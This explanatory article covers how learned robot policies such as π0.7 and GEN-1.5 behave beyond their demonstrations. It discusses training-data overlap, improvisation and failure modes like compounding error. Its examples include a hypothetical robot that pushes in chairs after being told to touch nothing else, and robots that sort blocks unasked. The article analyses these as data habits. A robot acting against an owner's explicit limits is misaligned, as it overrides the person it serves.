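# Robot behaviour outside the training data, and how people interpret it

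## What counts as a robot doing something it was not trained to do?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a program. In *Robotics — Vocabulary*, the international standards body ISO (2021) defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", where autonomy means the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. For decades engineers wrote robot programs by hand. Many newer robots run on programs that a computer has fitted to recorded examples, and they sometimes move in ways that nobody programmed, demonstrated or asked for. Such a robot may usefully push aside an obstacle that appears in none of its recordings, but it may also wave an arm to no effect or swing it into someone.

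People tend to say in all these cases that the robot "wasn't trained to do that". The phrase combines several claims, some easy to check and others nearly impossible. Telling them apart takes a little knowledge of how training works.

### Written movements and learned ones

An arm that welds car bodies follows a task program, which a draft revision of the vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines as the instructions that "define the specific intended task". The programmer need not write out every motion. In one method, she sets only the poses the arm must pass through, and a lower-level control program works out how the joints move between them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook from Stanford courses, that the arm may also use sensor readings to correct its motor commands as it moves. But engineers typically foresee the variations, prepare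 responses to them, and arrange the factory so that little else can happen. If the arm does something odd, they can look for the reason in a program.

A learned policy has no such text to read. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Gammelli and colleagues write it as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u when the robot and its surroundings are in state x. In current systems π is usually a neural network, whose output depends on a very large number of values that training adjusts, rather than an engineer choosing each one. The network returns an action for every state it receives, even if nothing similar occurred in training, so a robot can act in situations its training data did not cover.

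Training often begins with demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or of a robot under human control, doing a task. Frequently the person works by teleoperation: she steers the robot from a distance while a computer stores the camera images and the commands that went to the joints. The most direct way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning. Given recorded pairs of a state xᵢ and the demonstrator's action uᵢ, the computer adjusts the policy's values θ to make the mismatch between policy and demonstrator small, for instance by minimising

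Σᵢ ‖π_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

This sum measures how closely the robot matches the demonstrator in the recorded states. It has no terms for other states or for the demonstrator's reasons.

Demonstrations of one task give a policy little variety to learn from, so many developers now start by training a model on pretraining data, a large mix of recordings, images and text. A robot foundation model is a single large policy that learns many tasks this way, often on many robots. The usual kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA). To make one, developers take a model that already handles pictures and text and train it further on robot recordings, so that it can turn images and instructions into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a VLA from their company, Physical Intelligence, in *π0.7*. Its training data include demonstrations on many types of robot, runs by earlier policies, video from cameras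 that people wore, and images from the web paired with questions.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on task data, a smaller set of examples that teaches it one particular job. The two sets can differ enormously in size. In its April 2026 announcement of a model named GEN-1, the robotics company Generalist reported that the pretraining set held over half a million hours of physical activity, collected from devices that people wore, and no robot data. The company said it then added about one hour of robot data for each task in the announcement.

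A robot at work usually receives an instruction. This is one form of task specification, the general term for whatever defines a robot's task, which can also be a reward, a set of demonstrations or a rule. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a policy as a probability distribution over a sequence of future actions, given the current observation and, optionally, some words. In π0.7 the sequence is 50 steps long, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a new prediction.

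Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, in the real world or in simulation, and receives a reward, a number r, after each step. The computer adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Gammelli and colleagues stress that nobody tells the learner which actions to take. A robot can therefore finish training with a movement that no person ever made. Although nobody demonstrated that movement, the robot was still trained to make it, because training strengthened the movement when it scored well.

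### Three meanings of "not trained"

A hypothetical household robot has the job of clearing the dinner table. Its pretraining data cover all sorts of housework, including people wiping tables. Its task data consist of a few hundred teleoperated runs in which dishes go from the table to the dishwasher. The operators never wiped anything in those runs, but they had a habit of pushing the chairs in when they finished.

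On Monday the owner says, "Clear the table and wipe it." The robot does both. Wiping is not in the task data, but it is in the pretraining data, and the owner asked for it.

On Tuesday she says, "Clear the table and hang the napkin rings on the new rail." Suppose the robot hangs the rings, even though none of its training data shows anyone hanging a ring on a rail. The robot would still be doing something she asked for.

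On Wednesday the owner says, "Put the dishes in the dishwasher and touch nothing else." The robot loads the dishes and then pushes in the chairs. Pushing in the chairs appears a few hundred times in the task data but is not in the task specification. So the owner has reason to complain about the action that the training data support best. Gammelli and colleagues warn more generally that demonstrations contain a good deal that is irrelevant to the task, and that someone has to work out which parts the robot should imitate.

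The three meanings are not fully independent. Task data are part of the training data, so an action missing from all the training data, like Tuesday's, must also be missing from the task data. Whether an action was specified is a separate question, unless demonstrations are the robot's only specification. In that case, any action missing from the task data is also unspecified.

An engineer can watch an hour of recordings from end to end, so it is easy to check that a behaviour is absent from the data used to fine-tune a robot for a task. Its absence is unimpressive, though, since an hour of recordings leaves out most of what a robot could do. Some models need no fine-tuning for a given task, so their developers say instead that they collected no data for it.

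Saying that a task is absent from all the training data is a far stronger claim than saying that nobody deliberately collected recordings of it, and even the people who own the data struggle to establish it. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on several tasks for which they had not deliberately collected recordings, but they acknowledge that related skills may well appear elsewhere in the data, under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They report that their own robot data contained no episodes of the kitchen appliance tasks they tested, though similar appliances did appear in the human video and in datasets from outside the company. They also excluded the robot's own runs on such test tasks from training, which rules out one way that examples could have entered the training data, but not the others. Generalist goes further and describes some of GEN-1's recoveries from mishaps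 as "well outside the training distribution", but its announcement describes no search of the half-million hours of data that would support this. A safer interpretation is that nobody at the company set out to teach those recoveries.

Whether a robot's action counts as new depends on how precisely the action is described. Hardly any movement repeats the exact joint angles of a recorded one, but almost nothing is new if the description is as broad as "pick up an object and put it elsewhere". Wiping a ruler with a cloth might count as a new task, or as an old one with a new object. Anyone claiming novelty needs to state the level of description they are using, and many do not.

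A behaviour can also appear in the training data without being one the robot was meant to produce. The π0.7 training set deliberately includes failed runs. Human annotators marked the mistakes and scored each run for quality from 1 to 5, and in use the developers always prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. If the robot dropped a plate the way it was dropped in one of those failed runs, the movement would be in its training data, but as an example of what to avoid.

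The specification is too brief. "Clear the table" neither permits nor forbids pushing in the chairs, and it doesn't cover most of what a robot does in a kitchen. Generalist makes a fair point in the same announcement that success depends on the user and includes what the robot should not do, perhaps more than what it must do. An action the owner never mentioned differs from one she ruled out, and on Wednesday she had ruled out pushing in the chairs.

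Software can also add detail to a person's request before it reaches the policy. In π0.7, a separate part of the system may break "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator may supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A person who knows only her original request may think the robot opened the fridge unprompted, even though its internal instructions included that step. Her request is the right standard for judging whether she got what she wanted, while the machine-written steps help explain where the action came from.

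### Other causes that look the same

In the cases so far, the policy caused the robot's behaviour. If the robot stops halfway through clearing the table and draws its arm back sharply, the policy may have output that movement, but four other causes could also produce it.

The behaviour could be a scripted routine. Developers often combine hand-written and learned parts, which Gammelli and colleagues recommend in many cases, and a hand-written instruction might return the arm to its rest position when the battery runs low. Programmed motion alone can startle people. Near certain arm positions, called singularities, the joints may have to move very fast to produce an ordinary movement of the robot's hand, and ISO notes in its draft vocabulary that these speeds "can be unexpected to an operator".

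A person at remote controls could have pulled the arm back. Teleoperation usually uses leader-follower control, in which the operator moves one device and another copies its motion. ISO's published vocabulary classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a full robot. An onlooker cannot see whether a person is controlling the arm, and this can change within a single run. The π0.7 data include rollouts (runs of a policy on a robot) in which a person intervened partway through.

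Some unexpected behaviour comes from faults. A slipping joint can move the arm somewhere that no command sent it. A faulty camera is harder to classify, because the policy may respond to an inaccurate image just as it would to an accurate one, so both the sensor and the policy contribute to the result.

Finally, the maker may have built in a safety reaction that the owner doesn't know about, such as withdrawing the arm when a sensor detects unexpected contact. This reaction would normally be part of the control program, which, by ISO's definition, sets the robot's "capabilities, actions and responses". Usually only the manufacturer can change this program after installation.

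| What moved the arm | Record to consult | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Log of the policy's inputs and outputs, then the training data | The movement matches the policy's output; a search of the data shows whether anything similar was there |
| Scripted routine | Task program and log of the routines that ran | A written instruction for this movement ran at that moment |
| Person at the remote controls | Control mode, with times, and the operator's commands | The robot was under manual or remote control |
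| Mechanical or sensor fault | Fault log; commanded against measured positions; readings from other sensors | The joint did not follow its command, or one sensor disagreed with the rest |
| Built-in safety reaction | Log of the safety functions | A limit tripped just before, and the reaction overrode other commands |

Control mode in the table means who or what is in command at a given moment, whereas the π0.7 paper uses the term for whether the policy commands the joints or the position of the hand. The draft vocabulary separates manual mode, in which an operator has direct control, from automatic mode, in which the robot executes programmed tasks. This distinction helps to identify a remote operator. But a log that reads only "automatic" would probably not show whether the robot was running a written routine or a learned policy, because both can run with nobody at the controls.

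The training data are the last thing to check. Whether they include an arm drawing back matters only once the logs show that the policy produced the movement. But the person at the table has no logs, and neither does someone watching a video online, who must trust the maker that a caption such as "fully autonomous" is true.

What caused the action is therefore a separate question from how a person watching interprets it. The owner who sees her chairs pushed in may think the robot is being polite, or suspect that it ignores her. But the robot moved the chairs because some operators, months earlier, liked to leave a room tidy.

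## How can a robot produce useful actions that no demonstration contained?

The robot that pushed in the chairs was repeating a habit from its demonstrations. The robot that hung napkin rings on a rail is harder to explain, because no one did that in its demonstrations. Both policies came from the same kind of training, so the explanation starts with what that training does.

### How a policy goes beyond its recordings

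Ai and colleagues train π0.7 by adjusting its values θ towards this goal:

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

Training makes the recorded movements probable, given what the robot had just sensed and what its prompt contained. The symbol a_{t:t+H} stands for a stretch of recorded movement starting at time t, o_{t−T:t} for what the cameras and joint sensors registered up to that time, and C_t for the context, which is the instruction plus any notes or pictures that came with it. The policy π_θ assigns the movement a probability based on o_{t−T:t} and C_t. E_D averages the logarithm of this probability over the training data D, and max_θ means that the computer looks for the values of θ that make the average as high as possible.

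Suppose that 100 recordings show an arm reaching for a mug behind a vase, going round the left of the vase in 60 and the right in 40. If the policy gives the left-hand route a probability of p, the average log probability of the recorded routes is 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest when p = 0.6. A policy trained to maximise this average therefore learns both routes, roughly in the proportions of the recordings. A policy that outputs a single movement and is trained to minimise squared error, as in simple behaviour cloning, would average the two routes and hit the vase.

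Nobody could list all the options like this for real movements. Instead, π0.7 starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next stretch of movement. This method, called flow matching, only approximately maximises the formula above. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so each prediction is a sample from a distribution over behaviour.

The policy also produces a distribution in situations that nobody recorded. All the recordings shape the same values θ, so training on mugs changes how the robot handles jars. An unfamiliar situation often has familiar parts. For example, the recordings may include the object with another robot, and this robot with other objects. If the network has learned to treat the parts somewhat separately, it may give a high probability to a movement that suits the new combination, even though no recording contains that movement.

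A robot can also produce a long action that is new by combining familiar movements. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots make a new prediction two or three times a second, each time with new camera images. A robot can therefore lift a sheet of paper off a bowl by reaching, pinching, lifting and letting go. The recordings probably contain many movements similar to each of these, even if nobody recorded the whole sequence.

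The combination is not guaranteed to be sensible, because the formula has no term for whether a movement worked. The same process could also produce a movement that knocks the bowl over.

### What pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts add

Pretraining supplies the movements that a policy can recombine. Ai and colleagues tested how much the variety of these movements matters by training two versions of π0.7. One was trained without the fifth of the data that covered the most diverse tasks, and the other without a randomly chosen fifth. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data. The version trained without the most diverse data did much worse.

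Pretraining also helps with tasks the developers did record. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-0, the model before GEN-1, on three tasks, including folding boxes, and it succeeded 64% of the time on average. A version trained on the task data without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time.

Fine-tuning directs this broad repertoire towards one job. It works in gradient steps, each a small adjustment to the policy's values calculated from a batch of examples. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that the successor to GEN-1 can learn a simple task in ten or fewer. Ten steps changed the model's values by less than 0.15%, and the company suggests that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. That is plausible, but the percentage doesn't prove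 it, because a small change in a network's values can produce a large change in its output.

In the same post, the company also reports that the robots improvised more after fewer fine-tuning steps. It presumes that a lightly fine-tuned model stays closer to its pretrained behaviour, and so can draw on more of it when the scene differs from the demonstrations. If so, developers who fine-tune heavily for reliability may be making their robots less able to improvise.

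A detailed prompt narrows the policy's distribution of actions at run time. In the vase example, suppose annotators gave the top quality score to 50 of the 60 left-hand routes but only 10 of the 40 right-hand ones. A policy trained with those scores in its prompts would go left about 83% of the time (50/60) when prompted for top quality, compared with 60% for one trained without scores.

Developers can train on clumsy recordings without getting clumsy behaviour by including notes on each recording's quality and speed in the prompts. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and the whole set. Models trained with the notes kept improving as lower-ranked recordings were added, while those trained without them could get worse.

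Prompts can also override a habit, though words alone are not always enough. In the company's recordings of table clearing, rubbish goes into the bin and dishes go into a tub. When the researchers asked for dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models, which tended to follow the pattern in the data. Another test reversed a task in which a robot takes food from the fridge to the microwave. Verbal instructions were not enough for this, and the robot needed generated pictures of the scene it was supposed to bring about.

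### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

π0.7 has about 5 billion adjustable values. Some 4 billion belong to Gemma 3, an open model from Google that handles images and text, and 860 million to a smaller network, the action expert, which generates the movements. The image generator that draws the next goal is a separate model with 14 billion values. It needs about 1.25 seconds and four high-end processors for each set of pictures, and the arms keep moving in the meantime.

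Ai and colleagues used this system for their most carefully measured test of new behaviour. The robot was a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence had recordings of the pair doing other jobs, such as nesting plastic food boxes. It also had many recordings of people folding laundry by teleoperating a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, but none of the UR5e pair folding laundry.

Each trial started with a T-shirt flat on the table. To succeed, the robot had to make three folds, each within five inches of the intended line, and get full marks for neatness. With generated pictures in its prompt, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials and averaged 85.6% on a scale that gives credit for partial folds.

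For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation across all robots and knew the smaller robot well, but they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without practising first. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and scored 90.9% with partial credit.

The match is impressive, but the numbers are less certain than they look. The paper doesn't include the number of robot trials. Even if the robot succeeded in 80% of 30 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The human figure of 80.6% is also slightly odd, because 30 pass-or-fail attempts can produce 80.0% or 83.3% but nothing in between. The people were controlling the robot remotely, and the company itself calls it hard to teleoperate. They would surely fold a shirt better by hand, so the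 test compares the policy with skilled people working under a handicap.

The robot's movements differed from the demonstrations in a way that suited its body. On the smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it, but the UR5e arms came down vertically, which fits their reach and position better. A single UR5e arm also used a different method to put shirts into a bag. In the demonstrations, the smaller robot held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The taller UR5e picked up each shirt and lowered it in.

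Both movements are ordinary. Picking something up and lowering it into a container must be among the most common actions in any robot dataset, and the UR5e's recordings of other jobs may well contain many vertical grasps. But no recording contained this robot using a vertical grasp on a shirt as part of a fold. Folding also improved significantly when the image generator, which had learned partly from web images and videos of people, gave the policy a picture of a plausible next stage. So although the robot had no folding data of its own, its system had plenty of information about folding.

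Robots still succeed less often at new tasks. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, whereas it is often above 90% for tasks in the training data.

### Bananas, dustpans and other improvisations

In the shirt test, the researchers asked for the outcome and the policy adapted the movements. Generalist's models have also handled mishaps and objects that no instruction mentioned.

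While packing car parts into kits, a robot running GEN-1 sometimes knocked a washer so far out of position that its gripper no longer held it properly. Generalist reports that the robot recovered in three ways: it put the washer down and picked it up again, pushed it partway into a slit to help change its grip, or brought in the other hand. The company places these recoveries outside the training distribution, but they have at least two possible sources, which its announcement doesn't separate. One is the pretraining data, which record people at work, and people often fumble small objects and regrasp them. The other is reinforcement learning, which the company lists among its methods and which would strengthen any recovery that happened to work during training.

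GEN-1.5 can start on a task without fine-tuning. The policy takes in the last 30 seconds of what the robot sensed and did. An operator can fill part of that window with a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, recorded with a pair of handheld grippers or by the robot itself, and the robot then attempts the task immediately. This is in-context learning, the same ability that lets a language model continue a pattern after seeing one example in its prompt.

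Generalist AI tested it on ten short tasks, including opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of a wallet, and reports an average success rate of 59%. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The company also reports 66.5% after a single step on one minute of data, but that figure is for one task and isn't comparable with the averages.

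The operator can also combine demonstrations. In one case the window held two clips, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in a row, repositioning and changing its grip in between, which neither clip showed. Demonstrations from a simulator also worked on the real robot, even though the pretraining data contain no simulation.

Generalist's researchers fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese news report, the robot switched methods when they gave it a dustpan. Without being instructed to, it pushed the block onto the dustpan with its other hand, lifted the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl.

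In another test, the task data showed only a block going into an open bowl, and the model had received a single gradient step. When the researchers covered the bowl with a piece of paper, the robot could remove the paper, put the block in, and sometimes lay the paper back on top. Other robots used their free hand to pull off a Lego brick stuck to their fingertips, or turned a jar lid with two hands where the demonstrations used one.

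Some robots also sorted blocks by colour or category, although their fine-tuning covered only putting one block into one bowl. Generalist AI calls this a "tendency to organize" and treats it as a form of common sense. But nobody had asked them to sort the blocks, and a person who wanted all the blocks in the same bowl would consider this a mistake. Generalist had warned in April that such emergent behaviour can be a liability.

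These examples need more caution than the success rates do, because the company does not report how often the robot did what it did with the banana, the dustpan, the paper or the sorting. It says several of these behaviours happen "sometimes" and shows selected videos. The examples show that a lightly trained robot can do such things, but they do not show whether it does them in one run out of two or one out of fifty.

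### Why this happens

Generalist AI did not design the model or its training to produce in-context learning, and writes that the reason this ability emerges from pretraining is "difficult to pinpoint". It offers two hypotheses, both taken from research on language models.

One possible explanation is how events are spread through the training data. In recordings of daily life, an object or action that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, a pattern researchers call burstiness. Someone packing a box of glasses will wrap one after another, and then may not touch a glass again for months. The company suggests that the data may also be Zipfian, meaning that a few things appear very often and a great many appear rarely. In data like these, a policy can often predict the next movement better from the last half minute than from what is typical overall. Training would therefore favour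 a policy that adapts to recent events.

The other, more direct hypothesis is that the policy may have learned to detect and continue repeated cycles, which make up most physical work. A demonstration placed in the memory window would then serve as the previous cycle, and the robot's attempt would be the next one.

Both hypotheses fit the objective, since copying from the recent past would make recorded movements more probable, but the company hasn't tested either. One test would be to train a model on the same recordings with the repetitions cut out and see whether it still learned from a single example. Neither hypothesis explains another result. The company trained GEN-1.5 on continuous stretches of recording, whereas a demonstration loaded by an operator is followed by a sudden jump to a different time and place. Such jumps were absent from training, yet they degrade the model's performance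 very little.

The hypotheses don't cover the dustpan either, because the model learned that task through fine-tuning and had no demonstration with a dustpan to copy. The company's only suggestion for improvisations like this is its general one, that the model draws on a repertoire from pretraining. It describes adapting the model as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, the recordings should contain behaviour very similar to what the robot does, and someone should be able to find it.

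### Had the robot seen an air fryer before?

The best-known attempt to find such relatives involves an air fryer, a countertop oven with a pull-out basket. In the post announcing π0.7, Ai and colleagues describe asking a robot to load a sweet potato into one. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

Then a person talked the robot through the job, telling it to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in, and close the fryer. The robot did much better with this coaching. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it, whereas the paper scores the task by how many of four steps the robot completed. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont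 jamais apprises* reports that the researchers also raised the success rate by rephrasing their instructions, without changing the model or adding data.

Afterwards, the developers used the instructions from the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that breaks a request into steps. The robot could then load the fryer without a coach about as well as it had with one, although nobody had ever teleoperated it through the task. A person had worked out the order of the steps, and the policy had produced the movements for each one. Coaching alone doesn't explain the result, because the company's earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of help.

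The researchers wanted to know where the robot got its information about air fryers. They report that, after a lot of searching, they found two episodes the company had recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. They also found material in DROID, an open-source collection of robot recordings, that used a different type of arm, the Franka. They think these episodes look quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato.

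The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examines the DROID clip, in which the Franka arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. That is structurally very close to opening the drawer and putting in a sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions, or very similar ones, appear in the training text and a model gets credit for solving problems it may only have recalled.

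Press reports often mention only two related episodes, but not always the same two. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, for example, the two are one robot pushing an air fryer shut and the DROID robot with the bottle.

The Decoder's observation weakens the claim that the task was new. According to the announcement, π0.7 can perform tasks "never seen in its training data", but for the air fryer this is true only if loading a bottle and loading a potato count as different tasks. The paper is more careful and acknowledges similar appliances in outside datasets.

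Plain recall doesn't explain the result well either. The robot in the test had two arms on a mobile base, so it could not reuse the joint movements of a single Franka arm. It could have learned the order of events from the clip, which was to open the drawer and then put the object in. But even with the clip in its training data, it failed to carry out that sequence on its own, and the coach then supplied it. Most likely, the policy already had the component movements from many sources, the clip helped to some unknown degree, and a person put the movements in order.

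Ai and colleagues concede that the model may be generalising mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, but reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, their term for combining known skills to do new tasks. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts, because either way a user can ask for the task without anyone having to collect data for it.

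That answer is good enough for the user, but less satisfactory for someone who has to predict what the robot will do next. If success depends on the training data containing one closely similar appliance, it should fall sharply for appliances without such a match. A policy that can recombine freely should instead cope with many new pairings of familiar parts. Testing one air fryer can't distinguish these cases. That would take a series of appliances that differ from anything in the data by measured amounts, and the company tested only a handful of kitchen tasks.

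In the article that BusinessGhana carried, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that once a model starts remixing, its capabilities grow more than linearly with the amount of data. The paper's experiments show that diverse data help with unseen tasks, but they don't establish this faster growth. They compare only the full dataset with versions that lack a fifth of it, which is too few dataset sizes to show how capabilities grow with data.

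### What a search of the training data can show

Generalist AI checked more systematically for the brush-and-bowl task by running what it calls a nearest-neighbour language search over 1,891,392 scenes from pretraining. A search of this kind usually converts each scene's written description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a query, such as "scoop up a block with a dustpan", in the same way and returns the scenes whose lists are closest to the query's. The company says that the closest examples bore little resemblance to the task and that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody in the data uses a dustpan this way.

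If the search finds a match, anyone can watch the clip and judge it, as The Decoder did. A search that finds nothing is much less informative, because it compares descriptions, which leave out most of what happens. For example, one of Physical Intelligence's two air fryer episodes is labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". The other's label is about putting the basket on the left side of the counter, so a search for a robot closing an air fryer could easily miss it.

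The number of scenes is another reason for doubt. If the 1.9 million scenes covered all of the company's half-million hours of recordings, each would last about 16 minutes on average, and no short description could list everything a person's hands do in that time. A scene described as "cleaning the workshop" might include somebody nudging a few screws onto a dustpan and tipping them into a tin. If the scenes are shorter, the search covered only part of the data.

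Developers could compare images or movements instead of words, which would find examples that nobody labelled. But a search always returns a closest match, however different it is, so a person still has to decide how similar two examples must be to count as the same behaviour. Two clips of the same task may get a low similarity score because the lighting differs, and clips of different tasks may show nearly identical arm movements.

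Even a very close match doesn't show that the policy learned the behaviour from it. To test that, the developers would have to remove the suspect recordings, retrain, and see whether the behaviour disappears. The experiment that removed the most diverse fifth of π0.7's data did this on a large scale, but it doesn't show which recordings mattered. Training a version without the air fryer clips would be more informative. It would be expensive but probably feasible, since Ai and colleagues trained eight models from scratch for their laundry comparison alone.

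Removing a few clips in such a test would not remove what Gemma 3 had already learned when Google trained it, before Physical Intelligence added any robot recordings. Ai and colleagues think the robot's information about air fryers probably came partly from this earlier training on web images and text.

### Checks from outside the companies

Nearly all these results come from the companies that built the models. Clubic noted in April 2026 that no one had independently verified π0.7's performance using a shared method, because each team uses its own test conditions and criteria for success. Exame also noted the lack of widely accepted benchmarks, and added that the developer had mostly compared π0.7 with its own earlier models.

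According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, WIRED journalists watched robots running GEN-1.5 and remarked on their inconsistency, and the company confirmed that skills learned from a single example are less robust than trained ones. 华尔街见闻 reports a more enthusiastic view from Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models. He called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. His opinion is informed, but it can't substitute for repeating the company's results.

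Repeating them may become easier, because Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside developers could apply to use the company's latest models. They upload their own data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it on their own robots. Other developers are building larger models. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026), published the same day as the announcement, reported on one with ten times as many adjustable values as π0.7.

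Access of this kind lets an outsider measure how often a robot succeeds at an unfamiliar task, counting the failures that are left out of a company's videos. It doesn't let her search the pretraining data, but she could solve part of that problem by building the test object herself after the training data were complete. If she makes a container with a lid that has to slide before it twists, no earlier recording can show a robot opening it. Plenty of recordings will show lids that slide and lids that twist, but everyone would know which part of the task was new.

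## Why do learned robot controllers also produce useless or dangerous movements?

Company videos mostly show robots succeeding, so failures are easier to study in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a public competition in which a simulated robot does household jobs such as picking up rubbish or making microwave popcorn. The first challenge used a wheeled humanoid and gave entrants 200 human demonstrations of each of 50 tasks, more than 1,200 hours of recordings, according to Stanford's *call for participation*.

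Three independent researchers won a 2025 competition by adapting π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) report that their robot completed only 12.4% of its attempts in the final test and scored 26% with credit for partly finished tasks. The team labelled many of the failures by cause, but warns that it was trying to win and ran few controlled comparisons.

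### Small errors that grow

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the states in the recordings. If the gripper strays a centimetre from where the demonstrators went, the next camera image differs slightly from anything in the recordings. The next movement is likely to be slightly worse, and the robot strays further. Researchers call this compounding error. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

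To see why, let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance of an error at each step while the robot is still in familiar states. Suppose the robot never recovers, so that an error wastes the step where it happens and every later one. The robot is off course at step t only if it has made an error in one of the first t steps, and the chance of that is at most tε. Adding up these chances gives an upper limit on the average number of wasted steps:

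ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

Over a long task, the robot wastes about εT²/2 steps on average. This number grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps at which the robot can make an error and more steps left to waste after one. If the robot instead recovers from every error within one step, it wastes only εT steps on average.

If a robot has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in 500 steps is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). On average, a robot that never recovers from an error wastes about 107 of those steps, while one that recovers within a step wastes half a step. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises these averages to about 368 steps and one step.

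Five hundred predictions is a realistic number for a household task. The winning policy predicts 26 actions at a time and the robot carries out 30 actions per second, so an average BEHAVIOR task of 6.6 minutes needs about 460 predictions.

The BEHAVIOR recordings gave the policy almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. When a human operator failed at one step of a task, the simulation returned to the start of that step, and the data did not include the failure. Larchenko and colleagues found that small deviations from the recordings often made the policy output random movements or freeze. In one of the most common failures, the gripper missed an object and closed on empty air. The recordings hardly ever show a gripper reopening after it closes, so the robot stood still with its gripper shut. Someone watching might think it was holding something or had broken down.

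The team fixed this with a hand-written rule. If the gripper was closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the recordings, the program opened it fully. This rule alone roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. It did not improve the robot's aim, so many of the earlier failures must have come from the robot's inability to try again. Because of this scripted rule, the robot also looked persistent to an onlooker when it missed, opened its gripper and reached again.

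Developers can also change the data. In a method called DAgger, people add demonstrations that correct the errors a learned policy makes. Broad pretraining helps too. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports tests of four models on a real two-armed robot. ACT, a policy the researchers trained from scratch on each task, cleaned a dish with a sponge in 86% of trials when the objects lay where they had in the training demonstrations. Its success rate fell to 36% when the researchers moved the objects and to 12% when the objects were also new. The corresponding rates for π0, a pretrained model from Physical Intelligence, were 87%, 85% and 81%.

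Unfamiliar input can affect how a robot moves even when it has little effect on whether the robot succeeds. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) measured this for π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks. Changing the background lowered the success rate only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but the median task took 10.3% longer. Changing the camera view cut success to 69.7%. It also increased jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 48.7% at the high end of its range, which people near the robot would see as lurching.

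### Averaging two good routes

A policy can also fail by copying two good demonstrations at once, as with the 60 left-hand and 40 right-hand routes round the vase. Suppose that every route clears the centre of the vase by 20 cm, and call left negative. A policy that outputs one position u and learns by squared error has to minimise

0.6(u + 20)² + 0.4(u − 20)²

The minimum is at the average, u = 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −4. The gripper goes 4 cm left of centre and hits the vase. More recordings in the same proportions would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same average. Someone watching the arm move smoothly and directly into the vase may conclude that the robot did not see it, or even that it aimed for it.

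Generative policies, which sample one route or the other, largely avoid this, but they can still produce some movements that lie between the two.

### Impossible actions that remain

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) call a movement an "action hallucination" if it would break a physical constraint, for example by passing through a solid obstacle. They argue that part of the problem comes from how generative policies turn random numbers into movements, and that more data won't remove that part.

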